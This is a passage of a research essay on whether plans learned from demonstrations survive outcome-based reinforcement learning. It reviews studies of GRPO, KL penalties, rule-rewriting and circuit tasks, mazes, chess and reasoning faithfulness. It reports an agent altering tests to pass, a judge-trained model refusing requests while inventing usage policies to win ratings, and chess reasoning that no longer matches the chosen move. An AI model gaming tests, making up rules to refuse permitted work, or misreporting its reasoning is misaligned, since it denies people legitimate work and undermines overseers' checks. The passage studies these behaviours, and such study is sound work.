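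Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or combining given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other tasks, competition mathematics, and two safety benchmarks. For imitation, they used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points, for the larger models.

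| Model and trained task | Imitation: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Removing it made little difference except in the instruction-tuned Llama models, so the penalty was not the main reason the models kept their skills. Chen and colleagues credit on-policy data. Models still forgot severely when they were trained to imitate answers they had generated before training began, but generating fresh answers at the start of each epoch prevented most of the forgetting.

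Both papers therefore contradict the idea that outcome rewards quickly disrupt everything a model learned earlier. Further training to imitate someone else's examples is a greater danger to old skills. But both papers measure old skills by performance on other tasks, while the demonstrated plan for fixing bugs is part of the task being rewarded.

### The nearest successful policy

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with a pass/fail reward and under certain technical conditions, basic policy gradient training converges to the policy closest to the starting policy among all those that always succeed. Whether that policy still uses the demonstrated plan depends on why the plan sometimes fails.

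Suppose the bug-fixing agent's failures are all slips that it can learn to avoid. The nearest policy that always succeeds then consists of the starting policy's successful attempts, in their original proportions. Successful attempts using the full plan made up 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of all attempts, those using the abbreviated plan 6.9%, and those using the shortcut 0.1%. Dividing each by their total gives 88.5%, 11.4% and 0.2%. The agent uses the demonstrated plan almost as often as before, and the new policy is only 0.49 nats from the starting policy.

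Now suppose the failures are due to chance, as in the table of penalties. For example, a bug report may leave out something the agent cannot discover, so that a careful repair passes the hidden tests only if the agent guesses well. Neither honest plan can then succeed every time. The shortcut is the only policy that always succeeds, so it is also the nearest one that does. The agent abandons both honest plans entirely and ends up 6.9 nats from the starting policy.

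Real bugs presumably cause both kinds of failure. A preference for solutions close to the starting policy protects a plan to the extent that the model can make the plan reliable, but does not protect it from a shortcut that works where the plan cannot.

### What a small distance can hide

Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting against the *forward* KL divergence, which weights each option by its probability under the starting policy, whereas the penalty uses the probability under the trained policy. Forward divergence is sensitive to the loss of common behaviour, but it increases little when rare behaviour becomes common. Suppose the agent altered the tests in 0.1% of attempts before reinforcement learning and in 10% afterwards, with the relative proportions of its other behaviour unchanged. The violations would be a hundred times as frequent, but the forward divergence would be only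 0.1 nats.

The distances that researchers report for well-behaved training are also large enough for a policy to switch from mostly following the full plan to mostly taking the shortcut. For the bug-fixing agent, going from 90% full plan to 64.6% shortcut corresponds to a forward divergence of about 1.3 nats. Chen and colleagues measured the same kind of divergence for their two smallest models. With GRPO, it ranged from 0.4 to 4.1 on the instruction and knowledge tasks and was 34.9 and 70.6 on the arithmetic task. If these are totals in nats per response, five of the six runs moved further than the bug-fixing agent would need to.

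In the same measurements, distance did not reliably predict forgetting. The run with a distance of 70.6 lost nothing on the other tasks, while the same small Llama model, trained by imitation on instructions, moved 61.1 and lost 26.2 points. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between distance and forgetting was 0.52, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the relationship is not yet fully understood.

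Retained skills are also only indirect evidence about plans, because most of these tests score only answers. The two safety benchmarks come closer to testing a restriction, and the low average drops suggest that GRPO did not badly damage performance on them. But the training tasks did not reward unsafe answers, so these results don't cover the harder case, where a restriction gets in the way of the reward.

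### How much of a model comes from imitation

A broader argument for expecting imitated habits to last is that language models' behavior still comes mostly from imitation. Imitation provides something to learn from at every token, while a pass/fail reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt. Suppose random typing would complete some task with a probability of 10^−100, imitation raises this to one in a thousand, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. Imitation then doubles the probability about 322 times, and reinforcement learning doubles it about 10 times. Supporters add that models still reason in mostly readable language, although an outcome reward does little to encourage this.

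The usual reply is that a change can be important even if it involves little information. A model's factual knowledge takes up far more information than its goals or its general approach to problems, but a small change to those goals or that approach may matter more. Readable text also reveals little about how the model chooses its next step. Some supporters accept much of this and hold that reinforcement learning mostly refines when the model uses each familiar strategy.

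But reinforcement learning can displace a demonstrated plan just by reweighting strategies the agent already knows. Raising the shortcut's share of attempts from 0.1% to 90% also takes about 10 doublings, and nearly all of the agent's knowledge of programming would still come from imitation.

### Penalties in practice

Two game-playing agents used such a penalty to preserve human behaviour. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) learned the strategy game StarCraft II from records of human games and then by playing against other versions of itself, with a penalty for diverging from the policy it had learned by imitation. It also received extra rewards for following strategies taken from human games, so the penalty was not the only thing preserving human behaviour. OpenAI's VPT (2022), an agent for the building game Minecraft, first imitated videos of human players. Its developers added a KL penalty during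 reinforcement learning because the agent might otherwise lose skills before it could use them. For example, it can't earn a reward for smelting iron until it has gathered the materials, and by then it might have forgotten how to use a furnace. In both games the human habits eventually helped the agent earn reward, whereas a restriction that lowers the success rate does not.

Developers of reasoning models disagree about whether to keep the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits it as unnecessary, on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point anyway. The system raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from near zero to 50% on a set of competition mathematics problems. However, that model had not been fine-tuned on demonstrations, so it had no demonstrated plan to lose.

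In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) observe that arguments for dropping the penalty often concern models that have not been fine-tuned. They started with a small model that could already write coherent chains of reasoning, and kept a penalty to stabilise training and preserve variety in its outputs. The penalty's coefficient, β, was only 0.0001. At that value, if one plan succeeds one percentage point more often than another, the formula for the best policy multiplies its odds relative to the other by e^100. GRPO's rescaling changes the exact figure, and no real run gets near that optimum. Still, a penalty this weak can steady training without giving a demonstrated plan much lasting protection.

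The NVIDIA team also changed the reference policy during training. As training went on, the penalty could come to dominate and shrink the updates, and performance sometimes levelled off or fell. When this happened, the team replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimiser, which tracks past updates. The model then continued to improve over a sequence of eight runs.

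After a reset, the penalty measures distance from a model that has already changed. If the bug-fixing agent reaches the best policy for β = 0.1 and the developer then resets the reference, the next best policy multiplies the new shares by the same exponential factors again, which gives the policy for β = 0.05, with 64.6% shortcuts. In general, k completed rounds at strength β produce the same policy as one round at β/k. The distance from the current reference may look small in every round, so to know whether the demonstrated plan has survived, the developer would also have to measure the distance from the original fine-tuned model or, better, look at the plan itself.

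Some developers who train a model against a judge, a second language model that grades its answers, also omit the penalty. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way. It learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then declare the refusal appropriate. This strategy earned high ratings from the judge used in training, a stronger judge used for evaluation, and GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where the model beat a Gemini baseline in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

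Their standard runs had no KL penalty, because adding one had not improved performance. That doesn't show whether a penalty would have prevented the trick, because the evaluation judge rewarded the trick too. A penalty strong enough to prevent it would probably have lowered the measured performance. A developer who chooses β by its effect on scores will tend to reject any value that stops a model from exploiting those scores.

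## Experiments in which every step can be checked

In an artificial task with a complete set of rules, a program can classify every step a model writes, including steps that no demonstration contained. This can show how the model divides up its work after reinforcement learning, which its reward and its distance from the starting policy cannot. Abdulsalam and colleagues built two such tasks. They used a string-rewriting task to track the growth of compressed steps through a long training run. Their circuit task begins with demonstrations that break up a problem in one particular way, so it tests more directly whether the model keeps doing so.

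### The rewriting task

The task has an alphabet of 20 symbols. Each symbol can expand into one to three fixed strings, and each string contracts back to only one symbol. Suppose, as before, that "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" to "a", and also that "dff" contracts to "b". The model can then reduce "bae" to "bc", and "bc" to "a". It writes each step on its own line, with the word before the step, the rule and the position where it was applied, and the word after.

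The researchers sort the model's contractions into four classes:

| Class | Example under these rules | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | bc → a | One rule |
| Macro | bae → a | Two rules in sequence: ae → c, then bc → a |
| Parallel | dffae → bc | Two independent rules at once: dff → b and ae → c |
| Spurious | bae → d | No combination of the rules |

The model was a 12-layer Transformer with, judging by its dimensions, roughly 40 million parameters. It first learned to imitate random chains of 5 to 50 single-rule rewrites, some expanding the word and others contracting it. The chains contained only primitive steps and had no goal, so they taught the model which moves were legal but not how to solve a problem.

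For the reinforcement learning stage, the researchers made each problem by repeatedly expanding a target symbol into a long word, which the model had to contract back. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it was well-formed and ended with the target symbol. "Well-formed" meant only that each line had the right format and started with the word that ended the previous line, so an attempt with a spurious step could still earn the reward. The researchers trained the model using GRPO with four attempts per problem and a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001).

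The model could write at most 256 tokens per attempt. Every line contains the whole word twice, so long words use them up quickly. At difficulty level 1, the shortest primitive solution fits within the limit. At level 2 it is one step too long, at level 3 two steps, and so on. Level 1 made up 60% of the training problems, and levels 2 and 3 made up 20% each. The tests went up to level 6.

### From single rules to compressed steps

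At first, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened the behavior learned by imitation, and successful attempts consisted largely of primitive contractions. Macro steps started becoming more common near iteration 5,000 and overtook primitive ones near iteration 12,500. Parallel steps appeared later and became steadily more common. A researcher who stopped the run at iteration 5,000 could easily have concluded that the single-rule procedure survives outcome rewards.

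The model found new macro rules fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end of training, most of its macro steps reused rules it had already applied at earlier checkpoints, so the steps were not just luck.

Before reinforcement learning, the model almost never solved the harder problems. The researchers gave it 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level. At the five levels beyond the limit, it solved 10, 3, 1, 0 and 0 of the 16 problems. At each of the two hardest levels, it failed all 16,384 attempts, so its average success rate there was probably below about 1 in 5,000. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts, although the paper shows its success rates only as curves.

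Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model new solutions or only makes existing ones more frequent. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found that both sides can be right. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct. Reinforcement learning did not improve pass@128 on problems of that length. It did improve pass@128 on longer problems when the model was trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it could already solve occasionally. New procedures therefore seem most likely to appear on problems slightly harder than those the model solves reliably.

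### Imitating successes instead

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own successful attempts. Both methods used the same problems, number of attempts and KL penalty. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off. GRPO kept improving, and its lead was largest on the hardest problems.

Rejection fine-tuning failed even though it explored many non-primitive steps, including some valid macros. Many of these steps were spurious throughout training. GRPO kept the number of spurious steps low and found many more valid macro and parallel steps. This difference fits the push formula, in which a step's frequency in failures counts against it. Because rejection fine-tuning never trains on failures, the persistence of its spurious steps also indicates that some attempts with invalid steps earned the reward.

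The reward therefore did not enforce the rules of the grammar, but the model mostly kept following them during GRPO. Breaking a rule may not have increased the reward, because an invalid rewrite usually changes which symbol the word reduces to, and a model that saw only the word would then need luck to end on the right one of 20 symbols. The paper's main text describes the prompt as the word alone, but its appendix includes the target in the prompt. If the appendix is right, the model could have written the target symbol on the first line and stopped. Its adherence to the rules would then be more surprising, and may be largely due to how rarely the pretrained model skipped steps in this way.

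### Chains matter more than frequency

Whether the model learned to compress its steps depended on the chains it had imitated. The researchers varied a weight, ρ, that made contractions more likely in those chains. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, all with the same base weight, the next step is a contraction with probability 1/4 when ρ is 1 and 4/7 when ρ is 4, the value used in the main runs. A higher ρ produces more contractions and longer unbroken runs of them. Reinforcement learning never reliably produced macro or parallel steps when ρ was low, but both appeared earlier and in greater numbers when it was higher.

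To separate frequency from chaining, the researchers made a control dataset with about the same proportion of contractions as at ρ = 2, but with fewer in succession. The model trained on it behaved much like the one at ρ = 1. The model therefore needed examples of sustained reduction, not just frequent single contractions. The control is imperfect because the two ways of generating chains also favour contractions in different words, but chaining is the most obvious explanation.

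If this is true of demonstrations in general, demonstrating a procedure from start to finish, rather than showing its steps in isolation, also makes it easier for later training to shorten that procedure. A well-taught plan might then be more likely to change form than a poorly taught one.

### Demonstrations of gate elimination

The rewriting model never saw a worked solution. For the circuit task, Abdulsalam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, on demonstrations of how to simplify circuits of logic gates. Each gate takes values that are true (1) or false (0) and produces another. An XOR gate, with the symbol ⊕, gives 1 only if its two inputs differ. A small circuit might be

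g1 = B ⊕ B
g2 = A ⊕ g1

In A ⊕ (B ⊕ B), gate g1 computes B ⊕ B, which is always 0 because B never differs from itself. Gate g2 computes A ⊕ g1, so it always equals A. The demonstrations eliminated one gate at a time, writing g1 = 0 and then g2 = A. A macro step goes directly from A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) to A.

Qwen3-4B had presumably seen Boolean algebra before. To keep it from relying on that knowledge, the researchers replaced the gate names with arbitrary tokens and renamed the variables in every problem. Fine-tuning taught the model the meaning of the tokens, the output format and single-gate elimination, but none of the macro patterns that the researchers later looked for. GRPO then rewarded only the final answer, with a limit of 128 tokens per attempt.

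After fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 test circuits whose gate-by-gate solution fits within the limit, given up to 1,024 attempts at each, so the demonstrations had clearly worked. The researchers also tested four sets of 40 circuits, for which that solution is one, two, three and four lines too long. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them respectively, with only 16 attempts at each circuit.

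A program checked every line of these solutions. Each over-limit success used at least one valid macro step absent from the demonstrations, and none relied on an invalid step. The model had to compress its work because no gate-by-gate solution to these circuits fits into 128 tokens. It could have done so by guessing, but it didn't in its successful attempts.

The researchers also grouped the macro steps by pattern. In the table, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and X and Y stand for any part of a circuit. The last column gives the number of test circuits on which the model applied the pattern correctly, out of those where the pattern applies.

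| Pattern | Needed during reinforcement learning | Applied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

For each pattern, every correct use involved different variables, so the model had not just memorised strings. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also applied the idea to a pattern that training had never required. But the transfer was narrow. The model never used the last pattern, which depends on noticing that X appears twice. In the first three patterns, one part of the circuit always has the same value, so the model can replace it with a constant.

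### A valid form of drift

The model's plan structure drifted toward larger subgoals, but every enlarged step still followed from the rules. This drift is harmless or even useful if only the answer matters. It may matter when a demonstrated step also gave a person something to inspect. Someone looking for the line g1 = 0 would no longer find it. Similarly, if the bug-fixing agent merged reproducing a failure and diagnosing it into one script, a supervisor would have one less chance to check the agent's work before the edit.

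The token limit strongly favoured compression. On a hard circuit, a model that kept to the demonstrated steps could not finish within the limit and received no reward, so any valid macro step was valuable. The experiment shows that outcome rewards can lead a model to replace demonstrated steps with larger ones when the demonstrated steps use too many tokens. It gives much weaker evidence about plans that fit within the limit.

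The final check also made it hard to succeed by invalid steps, because the circuit had to reduce to exactly the right expression and an invalid step would usually lead to a wrong one. A software repair only has to pass the tests that somebody wrote, so an agent in a real repository may have an invalid shortcut that works more reliably than any valid way of skipping steps.

Both models are small by current standards, and so are the tests. Four successes on 40 circuits are compatible with a true success rate between about 3% and 24%. Abdulsalam and colleagues do not claim that large language models must go through the same phases.

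### Removing the length limit

Without a length limit, reinforcement learning would put less pressure on the model to merge steps, but some might remain, because a longer solution has more places to make an error. However, the model has to do more in each merged step. If merging halves the number of lines but doubles the risk of an error in each, it doesn't make a correct solution more likely.

Older work suggests that models will not shorten their solutions without such pressure. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?* that models, unlike people, have no motive of their own to skip steps. They induced skipping by repeatedly training models to produce shorter solutions that were still correct. After further training on a mixture of complete and shortened solutions, the models solved problems in fewer steps without losing accuracy. Because the method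 selected directly for brevity, the study doesn't show whether an outcome reward would have the same effect.

A maze experiment comes closer to a run without the limit. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes by imitating A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells to explore. It repeatedly takes the most promising cell off the list, which "closes" that cell, and adds its neighbours. The models wrote a line for each addition and each closing, then the path. A program replayed the search to check whether it followed the algorithm's rules. The models had a context of 32,000 tokens to fit long searches, but some failed attempts still filled it.

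GRPO then trained the models on 10,000 further mazes. One model worked on mazes without loops and the other on grids with randomly placed walls. Multiplying the reported accuracy by the reported share of valid searches gives these percentages of all test mazes of the kind each model trained on:

| Training mazes | Stage | Right path, valid search | Right path, invalid search | Wrong path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
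| No loops | Before GRPO | 77.6 | 2.3 | 20.1 |
| No loops | After GRPO | 88.0 | 1.6 | 10.4 |
| Random walls | Before GRPO | 45.6 | 10.6 | 43.8 |
| Random walls | After GRPO | 38.7 | 50.4 | 10.9 |

On the mazes without loops, the demonstrated procedure survived and became more reliable. On the random-wall grids, the model found far more correct paths, but the number it found with a valid search fell. The reward put little pressure on the models to keep their searches valid, because they could find correct paths without valid searches. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on demonstrations in which each search belonged to a different maze. These models never wrote a valid search, yet after GRPO they found a correct path in 99.5% of the mazes without loops and 98.5% of the random-wall grids. In the circuit task, by contrast, the successful solutions depended on correct intermediate steps.

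How reliably a model had learned the procedure may also matter. In further runs on mazes without loops, the researchers mismatched only some of the demonstrated searches. When a quarter were mismatched, the share of correct paths that came with a valid search rose from 85% to 92% during GRPO. The share fell from 81% to 74% when half were mismatched, and from 30% to 13% when three quarters were. The random-wall model, which also started at 81%, fits this pattern, but a handful of models is too few to establish it.

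Some of the decline on random-wall grids could be compression that the checker did not recognise. Across all five kinds of test maze, the share of attempts whose first error was closing a cell not on the list rose from 18% to 40%. A model makes this error if it leaves out the line that adds the cell or if it writes about a cell irrelevant to the maze, and the checker rejects both. The checker used by Zhang and colleagues is similarly strict. It looks for every quantity in a reference solution, so a solution that merged two calculations would score lower. When they added this check to the outcome reward, pass@1 rose by 4–5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations, and structural errors became less common. Such a reward discourages invalid steps, but presumably valid macros as well.

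A more decisive experiment would train the same fine-tuned Qwen3-4B twice, once with a limit of 128 tokens and once with a limit of several thousand, then compare how the two resulting models solve circuits that can be solved gate by gate under either limit. If macro steps replaced gate-by-gate steps only under the tight limit, developers could protect a demonstrated decomposition by giving the model enough tokens to carry it out. If the replacement happened in both runs, enough tokens alone would not preserve the decomposition. The longer limit would also let the model write steps that contribute nothing to the answer, so the researchers would need to alter intermediate lines and see whether the answer changed.

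## Experiments that vary the demonstrations given before reinforcement learning

In the maze experiments, models that imitated mostly intact searches kept the demonstrated procedure better than those that imitated mismatched ones. Several research groups have run similar experiments on language models. They fine-tune copies of one model on different demonstrations, apply the same reinforcement learning to each copy, and compare the results. Reasoning in ordinary language has no complete set of rules, so the researchers mostly rely on other language models to classify or grade it.

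### Habits that compete

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model, each with 3 billion parameters, for 250 steps of PPO. PPO is older than GRPO and, unlike GRPO, trains a second network to estimate rewards. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

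The researchers looked for four habits in the models' attempts: checking a result (verification), abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), naming an intermediate result to aim for (subgoal setting), and working back from the target (backward chaining). Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. The researchers therefore had a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write solutions that displayed chosen habits, and fine-tuned both models on them before reinforcement learning. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen had. It did equally well when all the demonstrated solutions were wrong, so it must have benefited from the habits rather than the answers.

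Subgoal setting is the habit closest to plan structure, and whether it persisted through reinforcement learning depended on which other habits the demonstrations showed. When the demonstrations showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Each of the two weakened habits persisted when the demonstrations combined it with backtracking alone.

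Gandhi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies useful habits and suppresses others. This doesn't fully explain why the same habit persists in one model and fades in another. The push formula may explain the difference, since it compares each attempt only with others by the same model. A model with all four habits can produce some attempts that rely on checking and others that rely on subgoals, and training reinforces whichever succeed more often. A model that has learned only backtracking and subgoal setting has less to replace its subgoals with. If this is right, adding a second useful habit to the demonstrations could cause a model to lose the first.

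Some of the changes are hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini identified the habits from the text. Early in its training, the original Qwen model wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without comment until it found the right one. This would lower a count of written checks, even though the model still recognised a correct answer when it reached one. Some of the apparent loss of subgoals could also be the model using them without writing them down.

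### One format out of several

Whole styles of solution also compete during reinforcement learning. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text and different mixtures of worked solutions. One mixture contained three formats: short programs by GPT-3.5 (a dataset called TinyGSM), programs in a different style by the open model Mixtral, and explanations in ordinary language by a Llama model. They then applied reinforcement learning to school word problems, without a separate demonstration stage. Each format has distinctive marks, so a program could count how many solutions used it.

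Within one pass over the problems, the small model was writing almost exclusively in the TinyGSM format. Its accuracy rose most during the same period, and its pass@64 later fell slightly. Raising the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some of the explanations in ordinary language with little loss of accuracy.

The most accurate format usually became dominant, but not always. One small model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in Mixtral's style and 28% in TinyGSM's, then switched to TinyGSM's. With twice as much Mixtral data, the initial proportions were similar and TinyGSM's style was still more accurate, but the model ended up using Mixtral's style and became less accurate.

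The larger model settled on ordinary language, which had been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM. Neither growth rule from the three-style calculation can produce this result if success rates are fixed, because a style that is both rarer and less successful always loses ground. The ordinary-language answers presumably became more accurate during training, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at answering in this format. A demonstrated plan that starts out less successful than a rival might likewise prevail if the model can still improve at it.

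Reinforcement learning also made small conventions more uniform. After it, a model whose only demonstrations were TinyGSM solutions was more consistent in copying the question into the program's opening description and in its choice of quotation marks around it. That choice can hardly affect the answer, so a convention can become nearly universal during outcome-based training even if it doesn't help earn the reward.

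Later work qualifies the idea that reinforcement learning only amplifies what a model already tends to do. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on traces that list several possible continuations before giving the best one, and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly amplified correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could make correct moves common even when they had been almost absent, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

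Shen and colleagues also compared these traces with demonstrations of the moves alone. Before reinforcement learning, the larger models had a higher pass@16 if they had imitated the traces, especially on the harder puzzles. They then used traces for every reinforcement learning run, so the two kinds of demonstration were not compared after reinforcement learning.

### Single moves or lines of play

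In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) carried such a comparison through reinforcement learning with a larger chess model. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on several kinds of chess data. In one kind, the model sees a position and immediately names the best move according to a chess engine. In another, it writes the best line of play for the next four to six half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), then the expected change in the engine's valuation of the position.

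The two main runs each used 60 million tokens of fine-tuning data, built around one of these kinds with other chess data mixed in. Both models then trained on the same four tasks using Dr. GRPO with no KL penalty, writing out their reasoning before each answer. The main task was to choose a move without a list of legal ones. The table gives results after reinforcement learning, and the last row also gives the score before it.

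| Measure | Single moves | Lines of play |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen moves that were legal | 98% | 93% |
| Average rank of legal moves chosen (0 = worst, 1 = best) | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Found the best of five moves | 60% | 57% |
| Found the worst of five moves | 58% | 62% |
| Moves mentioned in the reasoning that were legal | 83% | 88% |
| Quality of reasoning, from 1 to 10 | 5.0 → 2.2 | 4.9 → 5.1 |

The models played at a similar level, though those trained on single moves did slightly better on the main task. Training on lines made reinforcement learning more stable. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, graded how effective, efficient and faithful the reasoning was, and the quality score is the average of those three grades.

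gpt-oss-120b graded faithfulness in 400 attempts by checking whether the final move agreed with the reasoning. Two of the researchers also graded samples blind, and their faithfulness grades correlated with gpt-oss-120b's at 0.68 and 0.43. The model trained on single moves became unfaithful during reinforcement learning. In one attempt, its reasoning was about moving the king to f2 and activating the rooks, but it then moved a piece from b2 to b3. The model trained on lines mostly continued to play moves that matched its reasoning. Neither run used a KL penalty, so a KL penalty can't explain the difference.

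Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the first model had learned to choose good moves directly but explained them poorly, so it may have rationalised a move it had "already decided" on. Single-move demonstrations do train a model to go straight from the position to the answer. If the text written before the move doesn't influence the move, an outcome reward doesn't train that text to agree with it. The model trained on lines may have learned how a position develops, which would make its written analysis more useful.

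This result needs caution for three reasons. In smaller runs, with a quarter of the fine-tuning data and half as many practice problems, reasoning quality fell for both kinds of demonstration, from 4.7 to 2.4 with the single-move mixture and from 4.7 to 3.1 with the line mixture. The faithfulness grade measures only whether the analysis agrees with the move, and a model could choose its move first and then write an analysis to match. Finally, the line demonstrations were answers to a different question ("what are the likely next moves?") from the tasks in reinforcement learning, so the study doesn't show whether a model keeps a demonstrated plan for the rewarded task.

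One of the other datasets did demonstrate a complete plan, which was to consider several moves, explore the replies to each, abandon weak lines and pick the move with the best outcome against strong play. Models trained on this dataset did worse than models trained on ordinary reasoning by a stronger language model. In a separate test on a small model, 71% of the tokens in the dataset's solutions became almost perfectly predictable after fine-tuning. Most of these tokens belonged to stock phrases that linked the moves, so the model could learn to imitate the wording of a search without getting much better at evaluating positions.

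The researchers also extended Gandhi and colleagues' work by counting reasoning strategies before and after reinforcement learning, adding self-correction and tree search to the original four. Weaker models, which were more prone to reward hacking, almost always used fewer strategies afterwards. Among stronger models, some strategies became more common and others less common, with no clear pattern. The Countdown result, in which verification and backtracking became more common and subgoals less common, therefore does not seem to generalize.

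### Two measures of written reasoning

The chess study cannot tell whether the reasoning influenced the move. The test by Yu and colleagues that cuts the reasoning short addresses this directly. They call the quantity it measures *causal importance*. If p(k) is the probability of the model's original answer after only the first k of T reasoning tokens, then

causal importance = average over k = 1, …, T of D(p(k), p(T))

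Here D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. It is zero if p(k) and p(T) are equal. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.1 for the first 80% of the reasoning and 1 after that. With natural logarithms, causal importance is about 0.42. If the probability is 0.9 instead of 0.1 for the first 80%, it is about 0.03.

The second measure, *sufficiency*, tests whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. A program first deletes the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then follows the reasoning to an answer twice, once with the question and once without it:

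sufficiency = 1 if answer(question, reasoning) = answer(reasoning), otherwise 0

The reported values are averages over many attempts. A low value indicates that the text is too vague to follow. Text that omits steps can still get a high value, because a capable reader can fill the gaps.

Without demonstrations, sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks, and causal importance fell on 19. A task's sufficiency before training predicted its sufficiency afterwards fairly well (rank correlation 0.62). In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

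On hard competition mathematics, however, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 11% to 56%. This run also had no demonstrations, so outcome rewards can strengthen reasoning by themselves, presumably when the model cannot find the answer without reasoning.

### From no demonstrations to 512

Yu and colleagues then chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, including rotating a matrix, counting bits and solving small sudokus. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote step-by-step explanations as if teaching a student. The researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the reasoning in 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these, leaving out the final answers, and then applied outcome-based reinforcement learning. The approximate values at the end were:

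| Demonstrations | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Fine-tuning accounts for only part of these differences. In the run without demonstrations, reinforcement learning made the model rely less on its reasoning, reducing causal importance from about 0.1 to 0.05 and sufficiency from about 0.2 to less than 0.1. After demonstrations, reinforcement learning with the same reward increased both measures.

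This also fits the push formula. If a model's written steps are too vague to help, they are about as common in failures as in successes. A few good demonstrations make useful steps frequent enough to appear in some attempts, and those attempts succeed more often. Accuracy followed the same pattern, levelling off at around 30% without demonstrations and reaching roughly 50–63% with larger numbers of them.

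This is some of the best evidence against the view that demonstrated reasoning loses its function under outcome rewards. It doesn't show whether the plan stays the same, because neither measure compares the model's subgoals with those in o3-mini's explanations. A model that replaced the demonstrated steps with different ones could score just as highly. The eight tasks were also those where the model had the most to gain from demonstrations. It might well come to rely less on the demonstrated steps in a task where it can soon do without them.

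### Rewarding reliance on the reasoning

Demonstrations are not the only way to raise the two measures. In a further experiment without any, Yu and colleagues added one of them to the reward:

total reward = outcome reward + α × sufficiency

or

total reward = outcome reward + β × causal importance

When the researchers set α or β to 1, both measures rose regardless of which one they rewarded, and accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary outcome-based training. A model could score well on sufficiency by repeating the question in its reasoning, so the researchers also used a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained.

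The extra reward did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks where the model had almost never succeeded, since it contains no information about how to solve them. It could preserve a developer's demonstrated steps if the model depends on them, but it would equally reward a procedure that was never demonstrated. The causal importance reward is also higher when the answer becomes predictable only near the end, which might encourage a model to delay the decisive step.

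### Steps the model would not take by itself

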